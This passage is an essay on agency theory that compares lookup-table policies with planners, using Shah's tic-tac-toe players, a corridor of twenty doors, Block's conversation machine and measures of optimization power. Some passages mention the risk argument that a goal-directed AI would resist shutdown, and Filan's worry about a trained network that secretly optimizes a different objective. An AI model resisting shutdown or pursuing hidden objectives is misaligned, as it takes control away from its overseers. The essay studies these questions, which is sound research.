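# Lookup-table policies that reach targets without being agents

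## Fixed policies, targets and interventions

A lookup-table policy stores an action for each situation. A designer, a training run or some other process chooses the actions beforehand, and the system then only looks up its current situation and carries out the stored action. Such policies can get results that chance would almost never produce, which makes them a useful test case in the theory of agency, the study of what separates systems that pursue a goal from systems that merely end up at it. AI safety researchers care about the difference because many of their fears about advanced systems, such as the fear that one would resist shutdown, are predictions about how a goal-pursuing system would behave in circumstances nobody planned for.

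Rohin Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players. One uses the rules to run minimax, an algorithm that finds the best move on the assumption that the opponent will also play its best. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for every board. (The table needs at most 3^9 = 19,683 entries, because each of the nine squares has three possible contents.) Both players make the same moves in every game, so nobody can tell them apart by their results. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player loses to almost anyone. Shah thinks the minimax player seems to be trying to win and the table player doesn't.

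This is persuasive, but the players differ in their inputs as well as in how they choose moves. The minimax player receives the rules as an input, and the table player does not. If the minimax player isn't told that the rules have changed, it will keep lining up threes and lose too. If the table has a second set of entries for the reversed game, and some way of reading which game is on, the table player will play both games perfectly. So we learn more from the example about what each player reads than about tables. Separating these two differences takes a few definitions and a slightly richer example.

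### Policies, disturbances and rule changes

A policy is the rule that determines what a system does, given what it has observed. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a function π(s, a), the probability that the system takes action a in state s. In that notation, the probability of an action depends only on the current state, but a policy can also depend on the whole history of observations, or on no observations.

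The environment is everything outside the system, including the regularities that link actions to results. The target is the set of outcomes that count as success. An outside observer can choose the target, and the system need not represent it. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 1995) gives the example of a calculator's square-root function, which performs well without explicit knowledge of the standard by which others judge it.

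A disturbance changes the state in one run but leaves the rules of the environment as they were, while a rule change alters how actions lead to outcomes. An example from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference. A mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. Ice makes it slip the wrong way one time in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter pushes the mouse into the left square during a single trial, that is a disturbance, and right remains the better choice next time. If the experimenter instead puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten from then on, that is a rule change. Going right now finds the cheese with probability 0.3, and a mouse that has learned of the change should go left. Kenton and colleagues call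 the first kind of change an object-level intervention and the second a mechanism intervention.

A system adapts when it changes its policy in response to a rule change. A thermostat that turns the heater on at one moment and off at the next is not adapting, because its policy stays the same throughout. *Math for AI safety* (2026) goes a little too far in saying that a thermostat pursues its temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay fixed. If the heater is replaced with a weaker one, the same thermostat will keep it on for longer, and the room will still get warm if the heater is powerful enough. Engineers value feedback partly for this reason. The control textbook on LibreTexts lists reduced sensitivity to changes in system parameters and to outside disturbances among its benefits, and gives home heating as an example. But if the heater is replaced with a cooler, as Kenton and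 colleagues imagine, the thermostat will make a cold room colder. A system that still reaches its target after a rule change has not necessarily adapted, because its old policy may be good enough for the new rules.

### A corridor of twenty doors

In an example invented for this report, a system's target is the far end of a corridor with 20 numbered doors. Each door has two levers beside it. One opens the door and the other ends the attempt. Each door shuts again after the system passes. A system that chose levers by coin toss would reach the target once in 2^20 = 1,048,576 attempts on average. A sign at the entrance shows the wiring (which lever opens each door).

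Four systems reach the end every time.

The first is a recording. It plays back 20 stored actions in order, without any input. Control engineers call this open-loop control. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback* defines it as control in which the controller does not measure the output it controls. Russell and Norvig's example is a clock, whose hands should move the same way no matter what happens around it.

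The second system is a position table. It reads the number on the door in front of it and pulls the lever stored for that number, so it needs 20 entries. Shah's tic-tac-toe table is also a position table, because it stores one move for each current board.

A history table, which philosophers usually call a giant lookup table, stores one action for each possible sequence of observations. In the corridor, the policy reads the sign at the entrance and then the number on each door, and it looks up the entire sequence so far every time. There are 2^20 possible signs and an undisturbed run passes 20 doors, so undisturbed runs alone need 20 × 2^20 = 20,971,520 entries.

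The fourth system is a planner. It has a map on which each lever at each door leads either to the next door or out of the corridor. At every door it reads the number, searches the map for a series of moves from there to the end, and makes the first move.

As long as nobody changes the corridor, all four systems pull the same 20 levers. A measure based only on how improbable their success is must therefore give them the same score. A causal test can tell them apart by changing the environment and checking whether each policy responds.

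### The table-driven agent

The standard textbook version of the history table is Russell and Norvig's table-driven agent, a program a few lines long. It keeps a list of percepts (their word for observations), which starts empty. When a new percept arrives, the program adds it to the end of the list, looks up the whole list in a table that the designer has filled in completely, and returns the action given there.

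The trouble is the table. If P is the set of possible percepts and T is the number of percepts the system will receive in its lifetime, the table needs

|P| + |P|^2 + … + |P|^T

entries. The same chapter in a later edition, *Intelligent Agents*, has a toy vacuum cleaner that sees which of two squares it is on and whether that square is dirty. This makes four possible percepts. For ten time steps the history table already needs 1,398,100 entries, while a position table needs four, however long the machine runs. For chess the chapter puts the history table at 10^150 entries or more. An automated taxi with one camera would need, for an hour's driving, a number of entries whose exponent alone runs into the hundreds of billions.

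Russell and Norvig also object that building the table would take the designer far too long and that learning its entries from experience would take forever. They add that the table-driven agent has no autonomy, so it "would be lost" if the environment changed unexpectedly. This last objection applies only partly to a complete table, which has an entry for every sequence of percepts, including those that follow a change. Such a table goes wrong only if the change does not show up in the percepts or if the designer filled in the entry badly. Russell and Norvig grant that the program implements exactly the mapping the designer wanted.

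*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) argues that a table-based system facing an unfamiliar input or a new type of goal can only interpolate naively between its entries. This is true of any table with gaps, and all tables for complicated environments will have gaps. But the argument depends on how large a complete table would have to be. In a corridor of 20 doors, the entries for undisturbed runs would fit on an ordinary computer. A complete table also needs an entry for every order in which disturbances could bring the system to the doors, which takes more than 10^32 entries even if no run lasts longer than 20 steps. With 100 doors, the undisturbed runs alone would need more than 10^32 entries, while the planner's map would grow only from 20 doors to 100.

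### Three changes to the corridor

The systems come apart once someone interferes.

| Change | Recording | Position table | History table | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Someone carries the system back two doors | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Someone swaps the levers at door 7, without notice | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Someone swaps the levers at door 7 and updates the sign and the map | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |

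Carrying the system back from door 10 to door 8 is a disturbance. The recording still pulls the lever meant for door 10, which may well be the wrong one for door 8. Even if every lever it pulls happens to be right, it will stop in front of door 19, because it has 11 moves left and 13 doors ahead of it. The position table and the planner both take "8" as the current position and continue from there. The history table needs an entry for the unusual sequence in which door 8 follows door 10. A complete table has one, but a table that stores only the undisturbed runs to save space does not, so it would fail here.

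Swapping the levers at door 7 is a rule change, and without notice all four systems fail. The recording and the position table pull the old lever. The history table has read a sign that is no longer true, and its entry for that sign also gives the old lever. The planner searches correctly, but its map is now wrong. Anyone who watched only this trial would have to conclude that the planner responds to its environment no better than the recording does.

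An unannounced change is therefore a poor test of whether a system can adapt, since even people fail such tests. Kenton and colleagues distinguish pre-policy interventions, which happen before the system settles on a policy and which it can take into account, from post-policy interventions, which happen afterwards and without its awareness. Their method needs pre-policy interventions. *Math for AI safety* describes a similar setup, in which the agent learns which intervention is in force and responds with a policy. Its regret is the gap between its utility and that of the best policy for the changed environment.

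A system can learn of a change from a sign or through repeated trials. Kenton and colleagues let their mouse find out about the cheese through trials. None of the four corridor systems can learn this way, so after the unannounced swap they would fail at door 7 on every attempt. A planner that corrected its map after each failure would need only one failed attempt to adapt.

When someone swaps the levers and also updates the sign and the map, the history table and the planner both succeed, because the new sign leads to different table entries and the new map leads to a different search result. The recording reads nothing, and the position table reads only door numbers, so both pull the old lever and fail. To fix them in the corridor, somebody would have to rewrite one stored action in each. A real task can require much more rewriting. *Intelligent Agents* gives the example of a taxi when it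 starts to rain. A goal-based program updates one piece of knowledge, how well the brakes work, and all the relevant behaviour changes with it, whereas a designer would have to rewrite many rules in a program that maps percepts directly to actions.

### Storage format and response to change

The term "lookup table" describes how a policy is stored, not whether it adapts when the rules change. People often assume that lookup tables are non-adaptive, which causes no errors for recordings and position tables. The assumption fails for the history table, which is also a lookup table but matches the planner's results on every row.

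A system can also fail to adapt without being a lookup table. If the planner's map is fixed so that nobody can update it, the planner will still compute every move, but its results will match the position table's. Trained systems are a less artificial example. Kenton and colleagues point out that most reinforcement-learning systems, which acquire a policy by trial and error, would pursue a different policy only if someone retrained them in a different environment. After training, the policy is fixed and generally will not adapt, even if it is stored in a neural network rather than a table.

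The history table may not adapt in the strict sense, because its full policy, the function from sequences of observations to levers, is the same before and after the swap. The sign is one of its observations, and the table acts differently because that observation is different. But if this means the history table does not adapt, then neither does the planner, as long as the map also counts as something the planner observes. Alternatively, the sign and the map can be treated as information that arrives before the system settles on a policy for the run. The history table is then a collection of 2^20 position tables, the sign selects one of them, and the policy for the run does change. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) allows either choice. Its main definition measures how much observations influence a system's actions, and a variant measures how much they influence its choice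 of policy. The choice is partly a matter of convention, but it has to be the same for both systems, and then either both adapt or neither does.

The remaining difference between the history table and the planner is that someone had to find the right lever for every door under each of 1,048,576 wirings before the first attempt began. Russell and Norvig make the same point about their clock. If the manufacturer knew that the owner would fly from California to Australia on a certain date, it could build in a mechanism to reset the hands that day. The clock would then show the right time in Australia, but they suggest that the intelligence would seem to belong to the designer.

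## Thought experiments about lookup tables

Philosophers argued about history tables long before AI safety researchers used them to think about goals. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, mentioned a table-driven conversation program in passing in 1956, and Ned Block gave the idea its first thorough analysis in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was writing about intelligence in the sense of having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else.

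Block attacks a view that grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. Judges can be gullible or prejudiced, so Block first improves the view by leaving the judge out. In the improved version, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block writes "capacity" so that a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, still counts as intelligent.

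### Block's conversation machine

English has a finite number of words, and a typist can type only so much in an hour, so only finitely many conversations fit into an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which one party's contributions are sensible. To keep the answers consistent, they might write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine takes the judge's first sentence, finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

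In a tidier version of Block's thought experiment, the programmers store a history table in the form of a tree. They write one response to each possible opening remark, then one response to each possible reply, and so on until the tree covers an hour of conversation.

1. The machine has the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks that fits into an hour.
2. The machine is not intelligent.
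3. So the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun in advance. He compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The man's games are brilliant, but they are no evidence that he can play chess.

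Block considers his lookup-table machine unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary sort. Its origin doesn't matter to him, and he adds in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. He admits that he can't say what richer processing intelligence requires, but he doesn't think he needs to, since anyone can reject a definition of life that covers paper clips without having a better one.

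Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes. If so, Block's argument fails, because it depends on a machine whose behaviour doesn't reveal that it lacks intelligence. Block does consider a question that might expose the machine, one about the latest news, which the programmers could not have foreseen. He replies that a person who had spent 25 years on a desert island couldn't answer it either, and nobody would call that person unintelligent.

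### A table too large to exist

An obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block starts from the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and assumes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10^15 of them also make sense. An hour's test might contain 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree is smaller because it stores only one response to each remark, so only the judge's sentences multiply the number of branches. If the judge and the machine type 50 sentences each, the tree needs about 10^750 entries, which is still far too many to build.

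Block answers that the machine needs to be logically possible, not feasible. He is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. He also suggests that the machine might not break the laws of physics, because matter somewhere in the universe could be infinitely divisible and hold unlimited information in a small space. He adds that the programmers could restrict the test to the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a smaller tree with a few stock tricks for changing the subject. The machine needn't be perfect, because real people get bored and lose track of the conversation. But Block concedes that these measures only postpone the exponential growth.

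The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed an amendment that defines intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly by a method that averts exponential growth in search. Block thinks this concedes his point, because the amendment places a condition on internal processing. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. Some version of his machine may qualify if a system only has to postpone the growth for long enough, but human beings may not qualify if it has to avoid the growth altogether.

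Block's appeal to logical possibility works as a reply to a definition, but it is much less useful to someone who has just had a long, sensible conversation with an actual machine and wants to know what is inside it. No actual machine stores 10^750 responses, so a complete table can't have produced the conversation. Dennett's condition therefore makes good sense as a rule of evidence, even if it fails as a definition. The rule doesn't help with small tasks such as tic-tac-toe, because their complete tables are easy to store.

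### Goals as predictions

Block's machine matches an intelligent speaker in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Shah's two tic-tac-toe players match each other less closely, because they make different moves if the rules change so that three in a row loses.

Shah uses these thought experiments to examine what he calls the Misspecified Goal argument for AI risk, which says that a very intelligent system will make long-term plans to achieve its goals and will work against people if those goals are even slightly wrong. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, he says that attributing a goal to a system means predicting what it will do in novel circumstances. The prediction "it will try to win" holds for the minimax player under the reversed rules but fails for the table, so on this view only the minimax player has the goal of winning. The prediction that a system would resist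 shutdown also follows from attributing a goal to it, since a machine with the goal of fetching coffee can't do so when it is off.

Someone who thinks the table is an agent could say that its goal is to make the moves written in it. Predictions based on this goal are never wrong. Shah calls it a "weird complicated goal" and would exclude it, but he admits he has no theory of which goals count. That is a serious gap, because if every goal counts, every system perfectly pursues the goal of doing what it does.

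Checking a system for a search procedure doesn't determine whether it is goal-directed. Shah wouldn't call a program goal-directed if it searched through its possible actions for one that begins with the letter A. Many humans, by contrast, are goal-directed even though their brains contain no explicit goal that they use to choose actions.

### Behaviour or structure

Someone who thinks that only behaviour matters can accept everything Shah says about his two players. The players behave differently under the reversed rules, and a complete account of their behaviour includes what they would do under those rules. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued for this behaviour-only view in 2020. He wanted to give any two systems with the same behaviour the same degree of goal-directedness, and he thought that knowing their internal structure was, at best, a more efficient way to work out how they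 would behave. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* he adds that people care about a range of possible behaviours, some of them dangerous, and that even a purely structural definition would restrict how a system behaves.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic goal-directedness. A system is behaviourally goal-directed if explanations that mention goals predict its actions better than other explanations do. Whether it is mechanistically goal-directed depends on what happens inside it. The paper illustrates the distinction with an example from the theory of computation. A non-deterministic automaton is an abstract machine that can have several possible next steps for the same input. A deterministic automaton that emulates one is non-deterministic in its behaviour but deterministic in its mechanism.

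The best argument for looking inside a system is that its structure helps predict how it will behave in untried situations. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through many possible continuations before it moves. Its value network judges positions without any search and still plays well by itself. An observer would find it hard to tell from the moves alone which of the two was playing, but knowing which it is helps predict play in new positions. Shimi can accept this argument, because it uses structure only as evidence about unseen behaviour. The two sides need to disagree only about systems that would behave identically in all circumstances but differ inside. For generally capable systems, the standard example of such a pair includes a lookup table like Block's, which nobody will ever encounter.

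Michele Campolo tried to distinguish agents from lookup tables by the simplicity of their policies. The Kolmogorov complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Campolo writes K(π | D) for the complexity of a policy π when the program also receives a description D of the environment. If the entries of a lookup table follow no pattern, the shortest program has to list them all, so the complexity grows with the number of possible observations. "Leave the maze" is a short description of a policy, and it stays the same length when the maze gets larger.

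Shah objected that always choosing action A is also an extremely simple policy, but he wouldn't call it goal-directed. Campolo agreed, because such a system does nothing to ensure it can still choose A if something goes wrong. So simplicity is at most one part of goal-directedness.

Shah's own example raises another difficulty. A short minimax program can generate every entry in a correct tic-tac-toe table, so the table's policy has the same low complexity as the minimax player's. The recording in the corridor of doors is also simple, because a short program that receives the wiring can work out all 20 levers. Kolmogorov complexity depends on what a policy does and not on how a system stores it, so it can separate orderly policies from arbitrary ones but not a planner from a table that copies the planner's moves. To tell those two apart, one has to compare what the designs do across many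 environments, as in Shah's test and Campolo's proposal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, find technical and conceptual problems in both the behavioural and the mechanistic approach and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Shah had similarly allowed that when people describe a system as pursuing a goal, they may be reporting a fact about the system or only that they have no better way to predict it. But even if Rajcic and Søgaard are right about the word "goal", some of the facts in dispute don't depend on the observer, such as the fact that the tic-tac-toe table loses the reversed game.

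### Tracing the fit to its source

Very few ways of filling in a large table give good results. In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks how anyone came to have a table that does. (GLUT stands for giant lookup table, and GAZP for his Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle.) His subject is consciousness. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean something that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. A table that reproduces all the inputs and outputs of a human brain seems to be a perfect example, because it would write papers about consciousness just by retrieving entries.

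Yudkowsky's premises are that an extremely improbable match between a table and a human brain needs a source, and that when the match concerns talk about consciousness, the source will involve a conscious being. He then considers several explanations that a defender of zombies might give for the table's origin.

Yudkowsky argues that if someone computed the table's entries from a specification of a brain, that computation was conscious. If a quantum device generated the entries at random, then either the match is an incredible coincidence or something picked this table out of a vast number of others, and whatever picked it is probably conscious. If the philosopher stipulates that the table matches by luck, then the philosopher picked it. He concludes that in each case the table is no more a zombie than a cellphone is, because the words about consciousness that come out of a cellphone also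 originate with someone elsewhere.

Block had already considered a similar comparison, between the table and a two-way radio. He noticed that the person at the other end of a radio hears the question before answering, whereas the table's programmers finished their work before the conversation began and can't respond to what the judge types. For the same reason, if a rule changes, a person on the phone can hear about the change and think again, but the programmers can help only if they foresaw it.

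In the corridor, a recording made by coin toss would almost never contain the right 20 levers, so somebody who owns a working one should suspect that its maker knew the wiring. If someone filled in the history table by coin toss, the probability that its entries for undisturbed runs would all be right is 1 in 2^20,971,520. But the maker of this table needed only one rule, "pull the lever that the sign marks as the opener", and a machine to apply it some 21 million times. The improbability is therefore strong evidence that some creation process fitted the table to the corridor, but we can infer very little from it about how sophisticated that process was.

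A conscious or goal-directed source does not make the table conscious or goal-directed. Yudkowsky ends by asking what would follow if somebody drew the right table by pure chance, and says that in his opinion it wouldn't be conscious. This matches Block's footnote about the cosmic accident. When a reader of Shah's essay suggested that goal-directed behaviour had gone into making the tic-tac-toe table, Shah accepted the point and replied that the goal that picks out a behaviour need not be long-term or inside the AI system.

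Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations (the mathematical study of agency), turned the idea into a conjecture in 2019. He suggested that if a program behaves like an agent, then there is an agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention. An agent-like architecture, in his sense, is roughly a model of the world, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. A history table is not a direct counterexample, because finding the right table might require such a search. A program that prints every possible table isn't one either, because someone would still have to identify the right table.

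It is hard to define terms so that the conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture is both true and worth knowing. Garrabrant wanted "architecture" to be broad enough to include evolution. But if any correlation with the environment counts as a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes counts as search, the conjecture becomes almost trivial, since it then means only that reliable success needs information from somewhere. It is also trivial if "agent-like behaviour" is defined as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce. According to *Agent structure problem*, which describes later work by John Wentworth and others, the idea is still a "pre-formal conjecture", and its current version is only that a system with agent-like behaviour *probably* has agent-like structure.

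### Bottle caps and livers

A product of optimization need not be an optimizer. Daniel Filan uses the example of a bottle cap to argue against definitions on which a system optimizes for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system were absent or randomly rearranged. If the cap on a bottle of water were removed or had a hole punched in it, the water would probably leave the bottle, so by these definitions the cap is optimizing for water in the bottle. Filan rejects the definitions because the cap is obviously not optimizing for this and is only a rigid object that somebody designed to keep the water in.

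The definition could exclude the bottle cap by counting a system as an optimizer only if that is the simplest way to describe it, since "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of the cap. Filan's second example is his liver, which nobody thinks is optimizing his bank balance. Yet if it stopped working he would die and earn nothing, and he can hardly imagine anything a liver could do that would raise his balance more than functioning normally. The liver is also too complicated to be excluded by a similarly simple description.

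Another repair is to treat caps and livers as products of an optimizer rather than as optimizers themselves. This fits the cap well. Filan thinks it still gives the wrong result for the liver, because it would make the liver the product of an optimizer of his income. A working liver does help him earn money, but natural selection shaped livers long before anyone had an income. An object can have a useful effect and be the product of an optimizer, yet the optimizer may have been selecting for something else.

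Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* later pointed out that the definition also misses real optimizers. It describes a decent Go player who is thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if the player vanishes or starts to play badly. The player's side would be *more* likely to win without the player, so the definition implies that the player isn't optimizing for a win, which is absurd. A commenter replied that someone who wanted only the win should step aside for Shin, so playing on is a failure to optimize. This reply would have some force if the player knew about Shin, but the player doesn't, and is choosing good moves based on the information available.

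In the corridor, the recording meets Filan's definition as easily as the bottle cap does. Without the recording, nothing reaches the end, and if its actions are scrambled, it succeeds one time in a million. The planner also meets the definition, so comparing each system with its absence or with random action doesn't distinguish the planner from the recording. Filan would like a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that researchers could recognize an optimizer from its code before running it. He worries that training might produce a network that does its own optimizing for a slightly different objective without its developers noticing. When he later reviewed his argument, he knew of no such definition.

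### From possible systems to actual ones

Block, Shah and Filan each use a counterexample against a general claim, and one valid counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. If two systems act alike on every input in some fixed set, their behaviour on that set can't show whether one searches and the other retrieves stored answers, or who fitted them to the task.

We cannot learn from thought experiments, however many, how often trained systems resemble a lookup table. The examples were chosen because they are clear rather than typical, and Block said explicitly that he was not claiming his machine could be built in practice. Finding out how common such systems are takes experiments. Memory limits also matter, because they rule out complete tables for all but small tasks.

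These thought experiments also do not settle how dangerous a lookup table could be. Block argued that his method would work for more than typed conversation, since sense organs with finite resolution can receive only finitely many sequences of stimuli in a given time. With enough storage, programmers could therefore give a robot every behavioural capacity that humans have. Block would say the robot was no more intelligent than the conversation machine, but it could pick a lock or forge a signature as well as any person whose responses the programmers had written down.

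## Measures taken in one unchanged environment

Block and Shah used examples to argue that a lookup table can lack something other systems have. Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system steers towards a target, or how strongly its behaviour suggests a goal. Several of their measures give a stored policy the highest possible score as long as its environment is not changed.

### Optimization power

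The simplest of these measures looks only at results. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts with a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best, and a measure that gives every set of outcomes a size. If there are finitely many outcomes, the size can simply be a count. To score an outcome, one adds up the size of all outcomes that rank at least as high and divides by the size of the whole space. The result is the probability p that a random draw would do at least this well, and the score in bits is

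optimization power = −log2 p.

Getting the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes scores 2 bits, because p, the share of outcomes at least that good, is 2/8. Each further bit halves that share. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities soon become very small. Shuffling the letters of a book at random, for example, would take far more than a trillion attempts to produce a play as good as one of Shakespeare's.

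This outcome score measures how improbable a result at least this good would be without optimization. Yudkowsky also describes it as the surprise of someone who believes no optimization process is present. He therefore treats a high score as strong evidence of such a process, though for a recording the process finished before the run began.

A system that acts by coin toss reaches the end of the corridor of 20 doors with probability 2^−20, so the recording and the other three systems each score 20 bits for reaching it.

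Suppose that someone swaps the levers at door 7 without notice, and that we rank outcomes by the number of doors passed. The recording passes six doors and then pulls the wrong lever. A coin-tossing system passes at least six doors with probability 1/64, so the unchanged recording now scores 6 bits. The planner also drops to 6 bits, because its map is out of date. An outcome score therefore describes a policy together with an environment, and it can change when the policy does not.

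A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected to treating the score directly as evidence. If we knew that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result would be evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would produce a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. In the corridor, a planner with a correct map always reaches the end, so a system that stops at door 7 with 6 bits is certainly not such a planner. To use a score as evidence, we need to know how probable the result is if there is an optimizer, but the score gives only its probability if there isn't.

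### The choice of baseline

The recording's 20 bits depend on the assumption that an unoptimized system would toss a coin at every door. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this kind of assumption explicit by replacing the count of outcomes with a default distribution, representing our beliefs about what will happen if we don't act or if we take some default action. Different possible defaults for the corridor give very different scores to the same successful run.

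| Baseline | Chance of reaching the end | Score of a successful run |
|---|---|---|
| A system follows the sign at the entrance | 1 | 0 bits |
| "Reached" and "not reached" count equally | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Every number of doors passed, from 0 to 20, counts equally | 1/21 | 4.4 bits |
| A system tosses a coin at every door | 1/1,048,576 | 20 bits |
| Nobody pulls any lever | 0 | infinite |

The first row is less artificial than it may look. Yudkowsky remarks that people give little credit for solutions that seem obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would find the same solutions very hard. Someone who can read the sign likewise regards the right 20 levers as obvious. The coin-toss baseline is the most sensible for comparing corridor systems, because it keeps the same levers and removes only the information about the wiring. That reason does not come from the formula.

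One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so the score can measure difficulty only if the default reflects this. But then whoever chooses the default must already know how hard the task was. The commenter also imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first scores vastly more bits, although both are equally easy to press.

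Another commenter worried that learning how a system works makes its results less surprising and so lowers its score, until someone who knows everything finds no optimizers anywhere. The reply was that we should calculate the surprise assuming there is no optimizer, whatever we actually believe. This avoids the absurd conclusion but gives no reason to prefer one row of the table over another, since every row is a view about what would happen without an optimizer.

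Even a system with no information scores above zero on average. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* scores an action by its expected optimization power. If we rank outcomes by doors passed, a coin-tossing system gets k bits for passing k doors, so its average score is 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^20, which is almost exactly 1 bit. This is negligible compared with the 20 bits for passing all 20 doors, but it would matter in a corridor with two doors, where the maximum is 2 bits.

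A preference ordering also leaves out how much better one outcome is than another. The second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by measuring utilities from the worst outcome, but then someone can change the score by inventing a terrible outcome that never happens. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

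### Solved games and one-time costs

Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power*, discussing checkers, argued about whether a stored policy is still optimizing when it runs if it does well because somebody solved the problem earlier. One had suggested that a system that climbs the only hill in a landscape is less powerful than one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if both end up on equally improbable spots. The reply was that this is a question about effort, which depends on who is searching, since a problem that one mind finds as easy as "water running downhill" may defeat another.

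The same answer included an extreme example. Somebody had recently written a program that plays provably correct checkers from the normal starting position, so if the measure is ease of solution, checkers no longer requires any optimization power. Another reader objected that producing a known, deterministic solution may still have required optimization. A third agreed that the existence of such a solution can't settle whether any optimization is going on, but took the original remark to mean only that there might be none.

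Under Yudkowsky's definition, solving the game does not change the program's score. A perfect result is as improbable under random play as it was before, and the formula does not include how or when anyone found the moves. People who say that a solved game needs no optimization are thinking of the work left to do during play. They are right that a lookup table has very little left to do, but the score does not measure that work.

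Yudkowsky discusses the same difference in the case of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers did their work once, whereas the machine has to optimize each game separately. Someone who sees an obvious program for computing many solutions will give all the solutions together no more credit than they would give for writing the program. The recording is a more extreme case. If it runs 1,000 times, the probability that coin tosses would succeed every time is 2^−20,000, so the whole series scores 20,000 bits, even though its maker found the 20 levers only once.

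Another commenter complained that the score seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem. This is true in the corridor. With 100 doors, the recording is five times as long and scores 100 bits, but playing it back takes no more ingenuity.

Yudkowsky's post introducing the outcome score also contains a second test, which requires interfering with the system. He did not think that everything with a high score has a goal. If a coin always comes up heads, we can say so without saying that it "wants" to. He would call a system an optimizer only if that shortens the description of what it does and no better description avoids the idea. He says this happens when we can perturb the system so that its intermediate steps become hard to predict while its final outcome remains easy to predict. If someone carries the planner and the recording back two doors, the planner passes this test and the recording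 fails.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

An outcome score ignores how a system gets its result, so a measure of behaviour might give the recording a lower score. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. It is based on Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour. The calculation has four steps.

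1. Choose the variables that might be decisions, and a utility function U that the system might be pursuing.
2. For every level of expected utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. Randomness here means entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable the choices are. These policies represent all degrees of competence at pursuing U, with no further assumptions about how the system behaves.
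3. Find the one among them that best predicts the actual policy, by averaging the logarithm of the probability it gives to each action the system takes.
4. Subtract the same average for a prediction that gives every action equal probability.

In symbols, the goal-directedness of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ],

where D runs over the decisions, Pa_D is whatever the decision depends on, |dom(D)| is the number of available actions, and the maximum is over the policies from step 2. The subscript on E_π means that the average is over the situations and actions that π itself produces.

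The example is again a mouse, but this one observes where the cheese is and doesn't slip. The cheese is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without it, so the mouse's expected utility is 0.6. The most random policies move towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), where a larger β means greater competence. The best prediction has β = log 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 1/2) = 0.8, the mouse's rate of success. Its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A fifty-fifty prediction gets log(1/2) = −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese is perfectly predictable and scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, or log 2. The units are nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms; one bit is log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

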